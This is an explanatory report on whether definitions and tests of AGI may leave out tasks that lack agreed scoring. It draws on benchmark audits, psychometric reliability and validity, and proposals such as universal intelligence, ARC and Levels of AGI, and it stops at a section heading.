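# Should measures of general AI capability exclude tasks without agreed scoring?

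## The question and the measurement ideas it rests on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. To measure how close a system is to AGI, evaluators choose tasks, give them to the system and score the results, but some tasks are much easier to score than others. Suppose a laboratory asks an AI to fix a bug in a program so that a set of tests passes, and also to decide which of several research projects the laboratory should fund.

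Scoring the bug fix is routine. SWE-bench, a widely used collection of such jobs, pairs real bug reports from open-source software with the repairs that the developers eventually accepted. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) explains that the builders of SWE-bench kept a case only if the developers had changed the program's tests along with the code, and then ran those tests to confirm that they fail before the repair and pass after it. The AI gets the report and the old code and writes its own repair, which counts if the failing tests now pass and the tests that passed before still do. According to *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026), a partial fix scores the same as no fix, and repeated runs give the same verdict, so two engineers who disagree about the quality of the code will still report the same score.

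Nothing comparable exists for the funding decision. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews of 28,573 grant applications at four Norwegian funders, whose reviewers mark each application from 1 to 7. Differences between the applications accounted for only 18 to 29 percent of the variation in single reviewers' marks, depending on the funder. The rest came from the reviewers and the circumstances of the review. Reviewers whom the funders had picked for their knowledge of the subject disagreed somewhat more than ordinary panel members, the reverse of what the researchers had predicted. Hesselberg and colleagues point out that some of this disagreement is healthy, since people with different backgrounds catch different faults, but it leaves the AI's choice without a score that everyone accepts. The laboratory could wait to see how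 the funded project turns out, but the rejected projects never run, so nobody learns whether one of them would have done better.

In this report, a task is checkable if competent graders accept a common rule for scoring its results. It is judged if its score depends on judgement, on which competent graders may differ. The question is whether a measure of general ability may count the checkable tasks and leave out the judged ones. A definition or test of AGI that does this is called a restricted measure.

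An agreed score can still be wrong. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an audit of 251 repairs by an early agent built on GPT-4, in which 12.75 percent were wrong but still passed the tests. Another study it cites, of three systems, found that on average 7.8 percent of the repairs that passed were wrong. The audit of the GPT-4 agent was manual, so finding the errors took human judgement even though computing the score does not.

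Computer scientists who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess popularized the term AGI in the late 1990s and early 2000s to call for more breadth, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* How much breadth AGI requires, and at what level, is still disputed. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Defining AGI also doesn't provide a way to test for it. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, written for Google DeepMind, Burnell and Kelly (2026) say that the field lacks empirical tools for evaluating general intelligence. *Artificial general intelligence*, a reference page from the engineering association IEEE, notes that there is no agreed test for whether a system has reached AGI.

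In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that would read Shakespeare and grease a car. Machines kept struggling to handle objects, and common definitions of AGI then stopped including physical tasks, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recounts in the Scientific American article. Dropping judged tasks would need its own defence, because they would be excluded for being hard to grade rather than hard for machines.

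### Restricting a definition, a test or a forecast

There are three places where someone can leave judged tasks out, and the consequences differ.

If the definition of AGI covers only checkable tasks, a system that masters all of them is AGI by definition. Even if the system is hopeless at choosing research projects, that doesn't count as evidence against its being AGI.

A test is a sample of tasks that someone uses to detect AGI, however they define it. The result can be wrong, because a system may pass a test made of checkable tasks and still lack part of what a broad definition requires.

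A forecast criterion is the rule that settles a prediction. For example, a contest might ask whether AGI will exist by 2035 and pay out on "yes" once some system scores 90 percent on a named set of programming and mathematics problems. A sensible contestant will predict whether a system will reach that score by 2035, whatever they believe about AGI in any fuller sense. The organisers may define AGI broadly and have picked the problems only so that nobody could dispute the result.

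People who design tests for humans often restrict them for convenience, and there is nothing improper in that. The SAT, the American college admission exam, for example, has a total score from 400 to 1600 that combines a reading and writing section with a mathematics section. Students earn points in both for correct answers, which are easy to mark. The essay is optional and does not count toward the total. College Board, which runs the exam, still presents it as a measure of readiness for college, which clearly includes being able to write an essay.

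AI researchers do much the same with benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses "benchmark" to mean a task plus a metric, which together stand in for some ability of interest. In GSM8K, for example, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the one on file. Of the 445 language-model benchmarks the paper reviewed, 81.3 percent used exact matching, 13.0 percent used human ratings, and only 1.8 percent relied on human ratings alone. About one in eight drew its questions solely from readily available data.

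Exact matching is cheap and quick, which is reason enough to use it for many purposes, but the cost of testing has no bearing on whether choosing a good research project is part of general ability.

### Construct, score, correlation, reliability and validity

Psychometrics, the science of mental testing, distinguishes a construct, the attribute that testers want to measure, from a test score, the number they get. For example, a person's total on the Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale, a short questionnaire, is a score meant to measure the construct of self-esteem. Someone who fills in the questionnaire on a bad morning may score low even though their self-esteem has barely changed.

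The distinction is easy to forget when a test produces a number. Lippmann (1922), in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, warned readers of *The New Republic* against treating an intelligence test as a measure like a foot rule or a pair of scales. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) draws the same contrast for AI benchmarks, which measure abstract constructs indirectly and have no definite unit.

Nobody can observe a construct directly, so testers look at how scores relate to one another and to events outside the test. They usually use the correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores move together. At 1, the pairs of scores lie exactly on a rising straight line. At 0, there is no linear trend, and below 0, one score tends to fall as the other rises.

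*Validity of the SAT® for Predicting First-Year Grades and Retention* (Westrick, Marini and colleagues, 2019), a College Board study, compared SAT scores with first-year college grades for 223,858 students at 171 colleges. The raw correlation was .32. Colleges had already turned away many low scorers, which narrowed the spread of scores and made the correlation look weaker. The researchers corrected for this and got .51. Students with totals between 800 and 990 averaged 2.50 in their first year, while those with totals of 1400 or more averaged 3.51, a full letter grade higher. The correlation is strong by the standards of the field (the study quotes .20 for job interviews and later success at work), but many students still do much better or worse than their scores suggest. It matters for AGI that, to learn whether a total made of checkable answers was useful, College Board had to compare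 it with college grades, many of which teachers award by judgement.

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that is not measurement error. The standard theory treats an observed score *X* as the sum of a true score *T* and an error *E* that is unrelated to it, so that

reliability = variance of *T* ÷ variance of *X*,

which runs from 0, all error, to 1, no error. One way to estimate it is to give the same people the same test twice. *Reliability and Validity of Measurement*, a textbook chapter, reports a correlation of .95 between university students' scores on the Rosenberg scale and their scores a week later, which is very good.

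Human markers are a further source of error. Brimi (2011), in *Reliability of Grading High School Work in English*, gave copies of one pupil's essay to 90 teachers in a single American school district, all trained in the same marking scheme. The 73 who used a 100-point scale gave it marks from 50 to 96. The essay argued that abortion should be illegal, and Brimi concedes that the teachers' own views may have affected their marks. Reliability compares such disagreement with the real differences between essays, so it can't be calculated from a single essay. It can be calculated from the Norwegian grant data, where the 18 to 29 percent reported above is a reliability of 0.18 to 0.29 for a single reviewer. Averaging the three to five reviews that a typical application received raised reliability to between 0.50 and 0.65, still below the 0.75 that researchers commonly require to call it good.

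Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the construct. The textbook chapter distinguishes validity from reliability with a deliberately absurd example, in which a researcher believes that index finger length reflects self-esteem and measures people's fingers with a ruler. The measurements would be highly reliable, because they would agree almost perfectly from one day to the next, but they would have no validity as a measure of self-esteem. They would, however, be valid for choosing a glove size. Validity therefore belongs to a particular interpretation of a score. An SAT total of 1400 is decent evidence that a student will get good first-year grades, but interpreting it as a measure of originality requires other evidence.

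Scores on checkable tasks have an advantage in reliability, but a reliable score may not be a valid measure of general ability. AI researchers often don't address validity. Only 53.4 percent of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed presented any evidence for construct validity.

### When people read the score as the definition

A restricted test does harm only when its users forget what it leaves out and treat the score as the definition of the capability being tested, as happened in psychology a century ago.

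The American psychologist Edwin Boring proposed in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923) to define measurable intelligence as the capacity to do well in an intelligence test. He acknowledged that this was much narrower than the word's ordinary meaning and that a technical term would have been better. But he argued that a rigorous discussion had to start from something psychologists could measure, and he expected no harm as long as people kept the restriction in mind.

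Psychologists tested American soldiers during the First World War and put their average "mental age" at about fourteen. The figure meant only that performance on these tests stops improving, on average, at about that age, but by Boring's account the public took it to mean that Americans were a nation of fourteen-year-olds. Knowledge and skill presumably keep growing throughout adult life, and some competent army surgeons scored low on the tests.

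The same mistake is easy to make with AGI. A researcher can define it using only checkable tasks, state that restriction plainly, and announce that a system meets the definition. A reader who remembers only the announcement will assume that the system can also choose research projects.

Boring's proposal is an instance of operationalism, a wider doctrine that the physicist Percy Bridgman set out in 1927. It holds that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations" for measuring it, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009). The philosophy index PhilPapers describes the view as now widely rejected. One standard objection is that every new way of measuring would create a new concept, so a mercury thermometer and an electronic one would measure two different things. AGI by programming tests and AGI by mathematics tests would likewise be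 separate concepts, and nobody could sensibly ask which of the two was the better guide to general ability, although people who build such tests want to know this.

A restricted definition could still be right, but anyone who proposes one has to show that judged tasks lie outside general ability or add little to it, not just that they are hard to score.

The choice matters for forecasts because AI may master the checkable tasks and the judged ones in different years, and people plan around whichever date they hear. It also matters for AI companies' safety policies, which set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a company must adopt stronger safeguards. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) observes that benchmark scores already shape the evaluations companies run before releasing a model. A company that leaves judged tasks out of its tests needs to know whether those tests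 could miss a dangerous ability.

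## What it means for a task to have agreed scoring

Whether leaving out judged tasks does harm depends on which tasks count as judged, and many tasks are harder to classify than the bug fix and the funding decision.

A task has agreed scoring if competent graders agree that one rule settles how well someone has done the task as stated, and if they get the same score when they carefully apply that rule to the same result. Ranking essays by word count meets only the second condition, because every grader would get the same ranking but none would accept it as a measure of how good the essays are. The Norwegian grant reviewers have the opposite problem, since they share a scale but score the same application differently.

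The words "as stated" matter because a small change in wording can turn a checkable task into a judged one. For example, "Change this program so that these ten tests pass" is checkable, but "Improve this program" is judged, even if the programmer responds to both with the same code. The definition also needs an independent way to decide who is competent, such as training or experience, so that no one can make a task checkable just by declaring the dissenters incompetent.

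*Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026) offers a practical test that comes close to this definition. The test is drawn from work on Terminal Bench, a set of computer tasks for AI agents. If a task is well specified and two experts each write a program to check the results, working from the task's description, any solution that passes one program should also pass the other. Bercovich tells task writers to reject anything with subjective grading, such as a request to make a game more fun. The test is a little too strict to serve as a definition, because people can accept a rule they would never have invented separately, such as tennis scoring. Agreement can also rest on unwritten assumptions. An AI model reviewing one task flagged its instructions as insufficient because one of the task's checks relied on a person being less than three metres tall. Human experts share that assumption, so it doesn't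 harm the scoring.

### What agreement is often confused with

AI researchers usually talk about whether a task is "verifiable", a word that covers agreement and several other things.

A task can have agreed scoring and still be hard to check. Yang (2026), in *LLM's Verification Problem*, describes a job in which an AI finds a particular table in each of many PDF files and reads off the number in the second row and third column. The tables have irregular names, and some are images of uneven quality. Nobody would dispute what the right number is, but to check an answer a person has to open the file and find the table, which means redoing the work. Yang argues that a second AI model may not help much, because if checking is almost as hard as solving, it is unclear why anyone should trust the checker more than the solver. Tasks that are easy to check but lack agreed scoring are just as common.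 Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, counts whether a joke is funny among the things that are easy to verify. Each listener can tell at once, but listeners may disagree.

A machine can also compute a score that experts reject. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks that experts had already screened for unfair tests. At least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the model o3 did not solve consistently. The audit found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4 percent of these tasks. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a programmer who fixes the bug without creating a function of that name fails. The rate across all 500 tasks is probably lower, because the auditors chose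 tasks that were hard for o3, but the faulty tasks they found alone make up about 16 percent of the set.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in its place. It withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after a second audit estimated that about 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken. AI agents and human engineers both classified the faults, and their labels overlapped in 74 percent of cases, so even identifying what is wrong with an automatic test takes some judgement.

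People can agree on how to score a task without knowing the true answer. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of packing 11 hexagons of side one into the smallest possible larger hexagon. Anyone can measure an attempt and see that it beats the previous one without knowing how small the outer hexagon could get. A question can also have a true answer that graders can't agree on. Wei imagines someone who proposes eating only bison and broccoli. The diet either benefits the general population or doesn't, but finding out would take years, and until then competent nutritionists could disagree.

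People may also accept a score but want something it doesn't measure. Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, includes the time people spend watching videos among the things that AI can learn to optimise. A website can measure viewing time to the second, but viewing time doesn't measure how good the videos are. A similar problem arises in mathematics with Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, step by step. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman, writing in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), believes results that pass Lean's check but calls this basically an appeal to authority. Friedman thinks a mathematician has to study a result and be personally convinced in order to know that it is true. Lean's verdict, which Friedman accepts, doesn't measure whether any human understands the proof.

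### Wei's five properties and the "verifier's law"

Wei wants to predict which tasks AI will learn to do, and lists five properties that make a task easy to train on:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees what good solutions are.
2. Fast to verify: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scalable to verify: many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. Low noise: the check follows the quality of the solution as closely as possible.
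5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem.

Wei derives a "verifier's law" from these: training gets easier in proportion to a task's verifiability, and AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. The reasoning is based on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts, a check scores them, and the training process adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. When checks are fast and accurate, the process can make more adjustments, each based on more information.

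Only the property that Wei labels "objective truth" concerns agreement, and Wei explains it in terms of agreement without mentioning truth. Speed and scale concern the time and effort that checking takes. The PDF job is slow to check even though graders agree on it completely. Disagreement among graders produces noise, but a check can also be noisy when everyone who runs it gets the same result, as when a wrong repair passes the tests. A task with a plain right or wrong answer has no continuous reward, but its scoring may still be undisputed.

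As evidence for the law, Wei points out that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. Wei also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. That weakens the evidence, because it leaves few hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison, so we can't tell how much slower AI would have been to solve them. The law may well be right about training. Karpathy takes a similar view with fewer conditions, saying that an AI can practise a task if it can start again, make many attempts and get an automatic reward for each. Training of this kind can work whether or not experts accept the reward.

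Wei and Karpathy both describe what AI can practise, which doesn't settle what belongs in a definition of AGI. They also both expect AI to progress more slowly on judged tasks. If they are right, a measure that excludes those tasks will also tend to miss AI's weaknesses.

### Why scoring fails, and whether that justifies exclusion

A task can lack agreed scoring for at least five reasons, and the reason affects what someone designing a test or writing a definition may leave out.

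Checking a task may take too much work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* explains that evaluators need to run benchmarks automatically, quickly and regularly, which limits them to clean, closed tasks. *Benchmarking real work* suggests that all the grading a task ever needs should take about as much effort as having a human do the task once. If each grading takes 5 percent of that effort, the task can be graded about 20 times. The post also proposes a way to make grading faster. An engineer saves a copy of a project before starting a job and does the job as usual, then an AI attempts the same job from the saved copy. Having just done the work, the engineer can quickly say whether the AI's version would have been an acceptable substitute. As with exact matching, the effort of grading is a good reason to leave a task out of a particular test, but a poor reason to leave it out of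 a definition.

The outcome may come too late, as with the diet, and waiting for it is sometimes dangerous too. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, discusses research on making AI systems safe. The most direct way to test a safety method for superhuman AI would be to build such an AI and watch, but if the method failed, it would be too late to correct it. Researchers have to use safer and less direct evidence, much as a drug developer starts with a petri dish. But a method that would fail is a bad method even if nobody tries it. Delay and danger, like cost, make safety methods harder to test, but some people may still be better than others at choosing them.

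A task's goal may be unclear. If the description omits a detail, the task's author can add it, and nothing is lost if the task then turns out to be trivial, which Bercovich says happens a lot. In much professional work, though, finding out what the client needs is the hard part, and a tester who states those needs in the instructions has done that part for the AI. Unclear goals therefore justify excluding badly written tasks, but not tasks meant to test whether the AI can work out the goal.

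Graders may apply the same standard differently because one is tired or reads "well organised" more strictly than another. This measurement error makes a single mark less reliable, but testers can reduce it by training graders or averaging their marks.

Graders may also hold different standards. If one critic wants formal invention from a novel and another wants moral depth, more time or money for grading won't make them agree, and their average mark mostly reflects which critics the tester happened to invite. Someone could conclude that nobody is better or worse at writing novels, only better liked by certain critics, and that there is therefore no novel-writing ability for a definition of general ability to include.

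andreiski, in *AI working within norms, AI working on norms*, resists this conclusion by looking at arguments instead of verdicts. Philosophers have not settled whether people have free will. Take two arguments that they do. One says that people feel themselves to be the authors of their actions, and that this feeling is undeniable. The other says that the freedom people care about is the ability to act on their own reasons without compulsion, and that this is compatible with every event having a physical cause. Most readers, andreiski expects, will find the latter better, including readers who reject the conclusion that both arguments share. Standards are themselves open to argument. Feminist critics showed how the accepted list of great books had excluded women, and university reading lists changed.

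This doesn't show that standards converge, and they haven't on free will. But it does suggest that anyone who wants to exclude something for lack of agreed scoring should exclude particular comparisons and keep the tasks. Two critics with opposed tastes will still agree that many novels are bad, and a measure can count the pairs of novels that both would rank the same way. When good books of different kinds are closely matched, it may be true that neither is better. A definition could leave out those comparisons and still include writing.

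### Five cases

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked, usually by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The four-colour theorem and Fermat's Last Theorem both have one. If mathematicians accept the formal statement of a theorem, hardly any task has better agreed scoring than proving it. The difficulty is in translating between written and formal mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 percent of which came with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) argues that such code is an important signal, but that readers of AI-written code have to run some tests on it first, and that nobody had yet done so systematically for OpenAI's papers.

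Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, report that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, does not correspond to the written proof. A Lean proof can be correct and still leave the written argument unchecked. They also show that resolving the ambiguities in written mathematics is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. This doesn't rule out comparing one theorem with its translation, but that comparison requires a competent reader.

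A software patch has agreed scoring if the task is to pass a given set of tests, but not if the task is to write code that the project will accept. The evaluation group METR compared these two standards in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a program, and to merge it is to accept it.) Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI patches without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68 percent of these. After adjusting for that, METR still estimated that maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

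The models date from 2024 and 2025 and could not revise their work after comments, so the figure is weak evidence about current systems. The human patches are more relevant to the question of agreement. The maintainers rated about 85 percent of them as at least 80 percent of the way to being acceptable. They mostly agreed with the original decision that these were good patches, but disagreed with it about whether the patches were quite good enough.

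Checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it, as Wei points out, but disagreement over scoring is a bigger problem. Cunningham predicts that documents will come with checklists on which AI models confirm that the facts are accurate, the logic is consistent, the central idea is new and the writing is readable. Graders could probably agree on most of the facts and on plain contradictions. They would agree less about novelty and readability, and the checklist gives them no way to weigh a new idea against factual errors. A measure that excludes essays altogether therefore also excludes the parts that can be checked.

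**A company strategy.** Profits after five years are an unreliable score for a strategy, because a booming market can rescue a bad one. The note from the AI Security Institute suggests profit as a yardstick for a related task, writing a good document on company culture. But a company follows only one strategy at a time, so, as with the rejected grant applications, nobody sees how the alternative would have gone. The owners may also want different things, such as fast growth or a steady income, though they can settle that in advance.

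**Comforting a bereaved person.** The obvious grader is the bereaved person, but their opinion may change over the following months and may not hold for the next mourner. Onlookers also differ, since one may think it best to get the person talking and another to sit with them quietly. Nobody can reset the situation and try again, so the task also fails Karpathy's conditions for practice. People would still agree that some responses are bad. andreiski imagines a therapist who, when a client asks whether to end a relationship, thinks for a long time and answers that the client could break up or could not. Nearly everyone would call that useless, and would say the same of a friend who told a widow only that people respond to loss in a range of ways.

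### The line between checkable and judged tasks moves

Some tasks become checkable because someone prepares the materials for checking them. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics competition and a thorough set of tests for a programming problem, which take effort to create once and make every later check quick. Other tasks turn out to be less checkable than they seemed when graders look more closely, as OpenAI's engineers did at tests the field had used for years.

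Even in mathematics, the agreement that now makes proofs checkable came out of arguments about what to accept. andreiski retells a case study by the philosopher Imre Lakatos about Euler's formula, which says that in a solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces equals 2. Mathematicians thought they had proved the formula, but then someone produced a solid with a hole through it, for which the formula fails. They had to decide whether it counted as the kind of solid they meant, and they revised the theorem, the proof and the concept together.

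If a definition of AGI covers "checkable tasks" without specifying which ones, a system could meet it one year and fail it the next because critics had agreed on a standard for essays, even though the system hadn't changed. Anyone who wants a stable definition has to list the tasks or fix a date for deciding which ones are checkable, and then justify that choice.

A task may also look impossible to score because AI does it so badly. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, posted in August 2026, illustrates this with 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6. The author asked each model to write code that reproduces a 2018 experiment by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, in which two players argue over which digit an image shows. One player defends the true digit and the other a false one. They use a search procedure to choose their moves and take turns revealing pixels to a judge, a small neural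 network that sees only six pixels before it picks a winner. The author listed 14 requirements for correct code, gave each model three attempts and counted how many requirements each attempt met.

Almost no attempt reproduced the experiment until GPT-5, when most began to succeed. All three attempts by GPT-5.6 did. But the number of requirements met rose from GPT-3.5 onward. GPT-3.5 could define the network that recognises digits but got other parts wrong, such as training it on only a few pixels. GPT-4 Turbo left placeholders where the hardest code belonged. One of o1's three attempts was the first to contain a genuine search and debate. GPT-4.1 and o3 came close but made small mistakes, such as omitting a minus sign on the liar's turns, which made the two opponents cooperate.

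The author concludes that the ability had been building up for years while the pass/fail verdict hid it, and that in 2023 the task would have looked unsuitable for automatic scoring because the attempts were so poor that a check could have found almost no difference between them. These claims are slightly at odds, since the checklist did show progress from GPT-3.5 on. Both concern Wei's continuous reward more than agreement. Any competent researcher in 2023 would have agreed that GPT-4's code did not work, but researchers had no way to rank the failures.

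The test covers a single task, which the author picked as an illustration and scored with their own list of requirements. Counting requirements can mislead, because one missing minus sign can ruin an experiment that meets nearly all the others. The models were also copying a published experiment, so the original paper determined what correct code had to do. Researchers would have to agree on what makes an experiment worth running before they could write such a list for choosing the next one.

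## How existing definitions and tests of AGI treat tasks that are hard to score

Nobody behind a prominent definition of AGI argues openly that only checkable tasks should count. The proposals that come closest set numerical conditions. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) ties the label AGI to "hard gates with numeric conditions". At one of the lower levels, for example, a system has to keep improving for seven straight days in at least one domain. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) uses a similar scale that groups tests into families such as reasoning, memory and social interaction, and takes a system's worst result in each family. But a numerical condition can include judged tasks, since the Norwegian grant reviewers produced numbers too. Whether these scales are restricted measures depends on how people score the tests.

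Bringsjord and Schimanski, proponents of an older programme called Psychometric AI, held that a machine counts as intelligent if and only if it does very well on every established and validated intelligence test for people. They required the tests to be validated but did not require agreed scoring, and they later added tests of artistic and literary creativity. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter describe the programme in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) and object that a machine could pass such tests with a collection of special-purpose programs for number sequences, verbal analogies and so on, and be almost useless at anything else.

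### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that would apply to any machine. They began with what psychologists had said about human intelligence, including Alfred Binet, a pioneer of intelligence testing, who thought the fundamental faculty was "judgement, otherwise called good sense". From these definitions they distilled the idea of an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned it into a formula:

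Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, which chooses each action in light of everything it has seen so far.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward between 0 and 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments where this total can't exceed 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
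- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Every extra bit halves it, so an environment with a 20-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 30-bit description.
- Σ means that we add up the weighted rewards from all environments that respect the limit on reward and follow rules a computer could run.
- Υ(π), the resulting sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins after a correct guess. If the coins are fair, a player who always guesses one head wins half the rounds, while a player who always guesses two wins a quarter. The payout is part of the game, so nobody can dispute how well either player did. The same is true of every environment in the formula, because each comes with a reward. Legg and Hutter count the lack of subjective criteria among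 the definition's merits.

The formula favors agents that can get reward in many environments. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played world-class chess, would get a high reward in the chess environment, but this is only one term in the sum, and a small one because chess takes many bits to describe. Deep Blue would get little reward anywhere else. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher overall, because it can learn a little in very many environments.

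The sum can include judged tasks, but only by treating each judge as an environment. Legg and Hutter see no evidence against the idea that a computer could simulate the physical universe. If one could, it could also simulate a literary critic who rewards novels. A critic who wants formal invention and a critic who wants moral depth would be two environments, and the formula would count an agent's success with each, so nobody would have to decide which critic is right. But a program that simulates a human critic would presumably be very long, so both critics would have almost no weight, and writing terrible novels would barely lower an agent's score.

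The definition also depends on disputable choices. The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, and Legg and Hutter concede that a different reference machine can change which of two agents scores higher. They expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents, but they have no elegant solution. They give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their wide range of environments but rejects weighting them by Occam's razor.

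Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward. Legg and Hutter had already responded to the objection that a definition should be practical. They compared it to defining a random sequence as one that passes a particular list of statistical tests. Someone could then construct a sequence with a regular pattern that passes every test on the list, and it would be random by definition. Legg and Hutter would rather keep the strong definition, accept that tests for it are imperfect, and look for better ones.

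That argument is a good one against defining AGI by whatever we can currently check, though the people who make it use a formula that contains only tasks with built-in scores. They chose that form to make the definition general and precise, so it would be wrong to cite them as saying that research planning or comforting the bereaved lies outside intelligence.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, also attaches a score to every task but leaves the choice of tasks to the user. The framework defines a task as an environment together with a function that turns the history of what happened into a number. Under this definition, the statement "this system is AGI" has no meaning until someone specifies the set of tasks, how often each occurs, how to measure performance, and what resources the system may use. A user can include novel writing by choosing a function such as the average mark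 from five critics, and the mathematics doesn't require other critics to accept that function.

Majumdar shows that a system can meet the definition for one mix of tasks and fail it after an arbitrarily small change to the mix. So a system that counts as AGI on checkable tasks might lose the label if even a few judged tasks were added. Whether a real system would lose it is an empirical question. Majumdar also criticises the idea of a universal problem solver. No system can solve literally any problem, because some problems are impossible for any program. If we narrow the set of problems until such a system can exist, the meaning of the claim depends entirely on which problems we keep. Similarly, the meaning of "AGI on checkable tasks" comes mostly from the restriction to checkable tasks.

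### Learning efficiency and the ARC puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks that skill at particular tasks is the wrong thing to measure. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* explains that with enough training data or built-in knowledge, a developer can make a system skilled at a task even if it is bad at handling anything new. In 2019 Chollet proposed to define intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account its prior knowledge, how much experience it had and how hard it was to generalise from that experience. ARC Prize, the organisation behind a series of tests based on this idea, defines AGI as a system that matches the learning efficiency of humans.

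The definition of intelligence in "On the Measure of Intelligence" applies to "a scope of tasks" and doesn't limit the scope, so both learning to edit novels and learning to solve puzzles could count. The ARC tests are much narrower. In the original puzzles, the solver looks at a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies the rule to a new grid. An answer is correct only if every cell is correct.

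To be fair to all test-takers, ARC Prize limits its puzzles to "core knowledge", the basic concepts that humans are born with or acquire very early. A task in written English would disadvantage people who don't know English and any AI that hadn't trained on a lot of text. The limit has much the same effect as excluding judged tasks, because novels, grant applications and condolences all depend on language and culture.

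Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, reports that the best entry in the 2025 ARC competition solved 24 percent of a private set of puzzles that humans solve with ease. That figure is too old to be a good guide to current models, but it shows why the puzzles got attention. ARC Prize argues that the ability to learn and reason is a prerequisite for an intelligence that can speed up innovation. If so, a system that fails the puzzles is missing something important. Solving them would show that a system has the prerequisite, but we would still have to find out whether it can innovate.

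### Tasks that people value or pay for

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind started from the tasks that people care about. In *Position* (2023), they proposed "Levels of AGI", a framework that rates systems on how wide a range of tasks they can do and how well. Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?* that a "competent" AGI matches the median skilled human at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and an "expert" AGI matches the 90th percentile. The range includes metacognitive tasks, such as planning and evaluating one's own work.

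One of the six principles in *Levels of AGI* is that test tasks should correspond to real tasks that people value. The news site The Decoder notes that this includes social and artistic value as well as economic value. *Levels of AGI* accepts that following this principle may mean giving up traditional metrics that are "easy to automate or quantify" but may miss the skills people would want from an AGI. This is the most direct rejection of restricted measures among the definitions discussed here.

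Morris and colleagues don't provide a test for their levels, however. They discuss what future benchmarks would need and call the requirements challenging. A company could adopt the levels, test its system only on programming and mathematics because those tests already exist, and announce a level. This would ignore the principle about valuable tasks, but nothing in the levels would prevent it.

OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Tasks that are hard to score count if someone pays for them, so the definition includes a grief counsellor's work but not a friend's condolences. On Todd's reading, a system would meet the definition if employers preferred it to a human for almost any job. Employers routinely make such choices without an agreed scoring rule, and they can disagree with one another.

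However, because the definition says "most", a system could in principle meet it without being any good at hard-to-score tasks, if checkable tasks made up more than half of economically valuable work. In practice, many jobs combine both kinds of task. A programmer's patch, for example, has to pass the tests and also satisfy the people who maintain the program.

OpenAI and Microsoft have also reportedly considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Accountants could largely agree on whether a system had reached that figure, so the scoring would be fairly objective without restricting the tasks. But profit is a poor sign of generality. *A Definition of AGI* points out that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

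### A score out of 100

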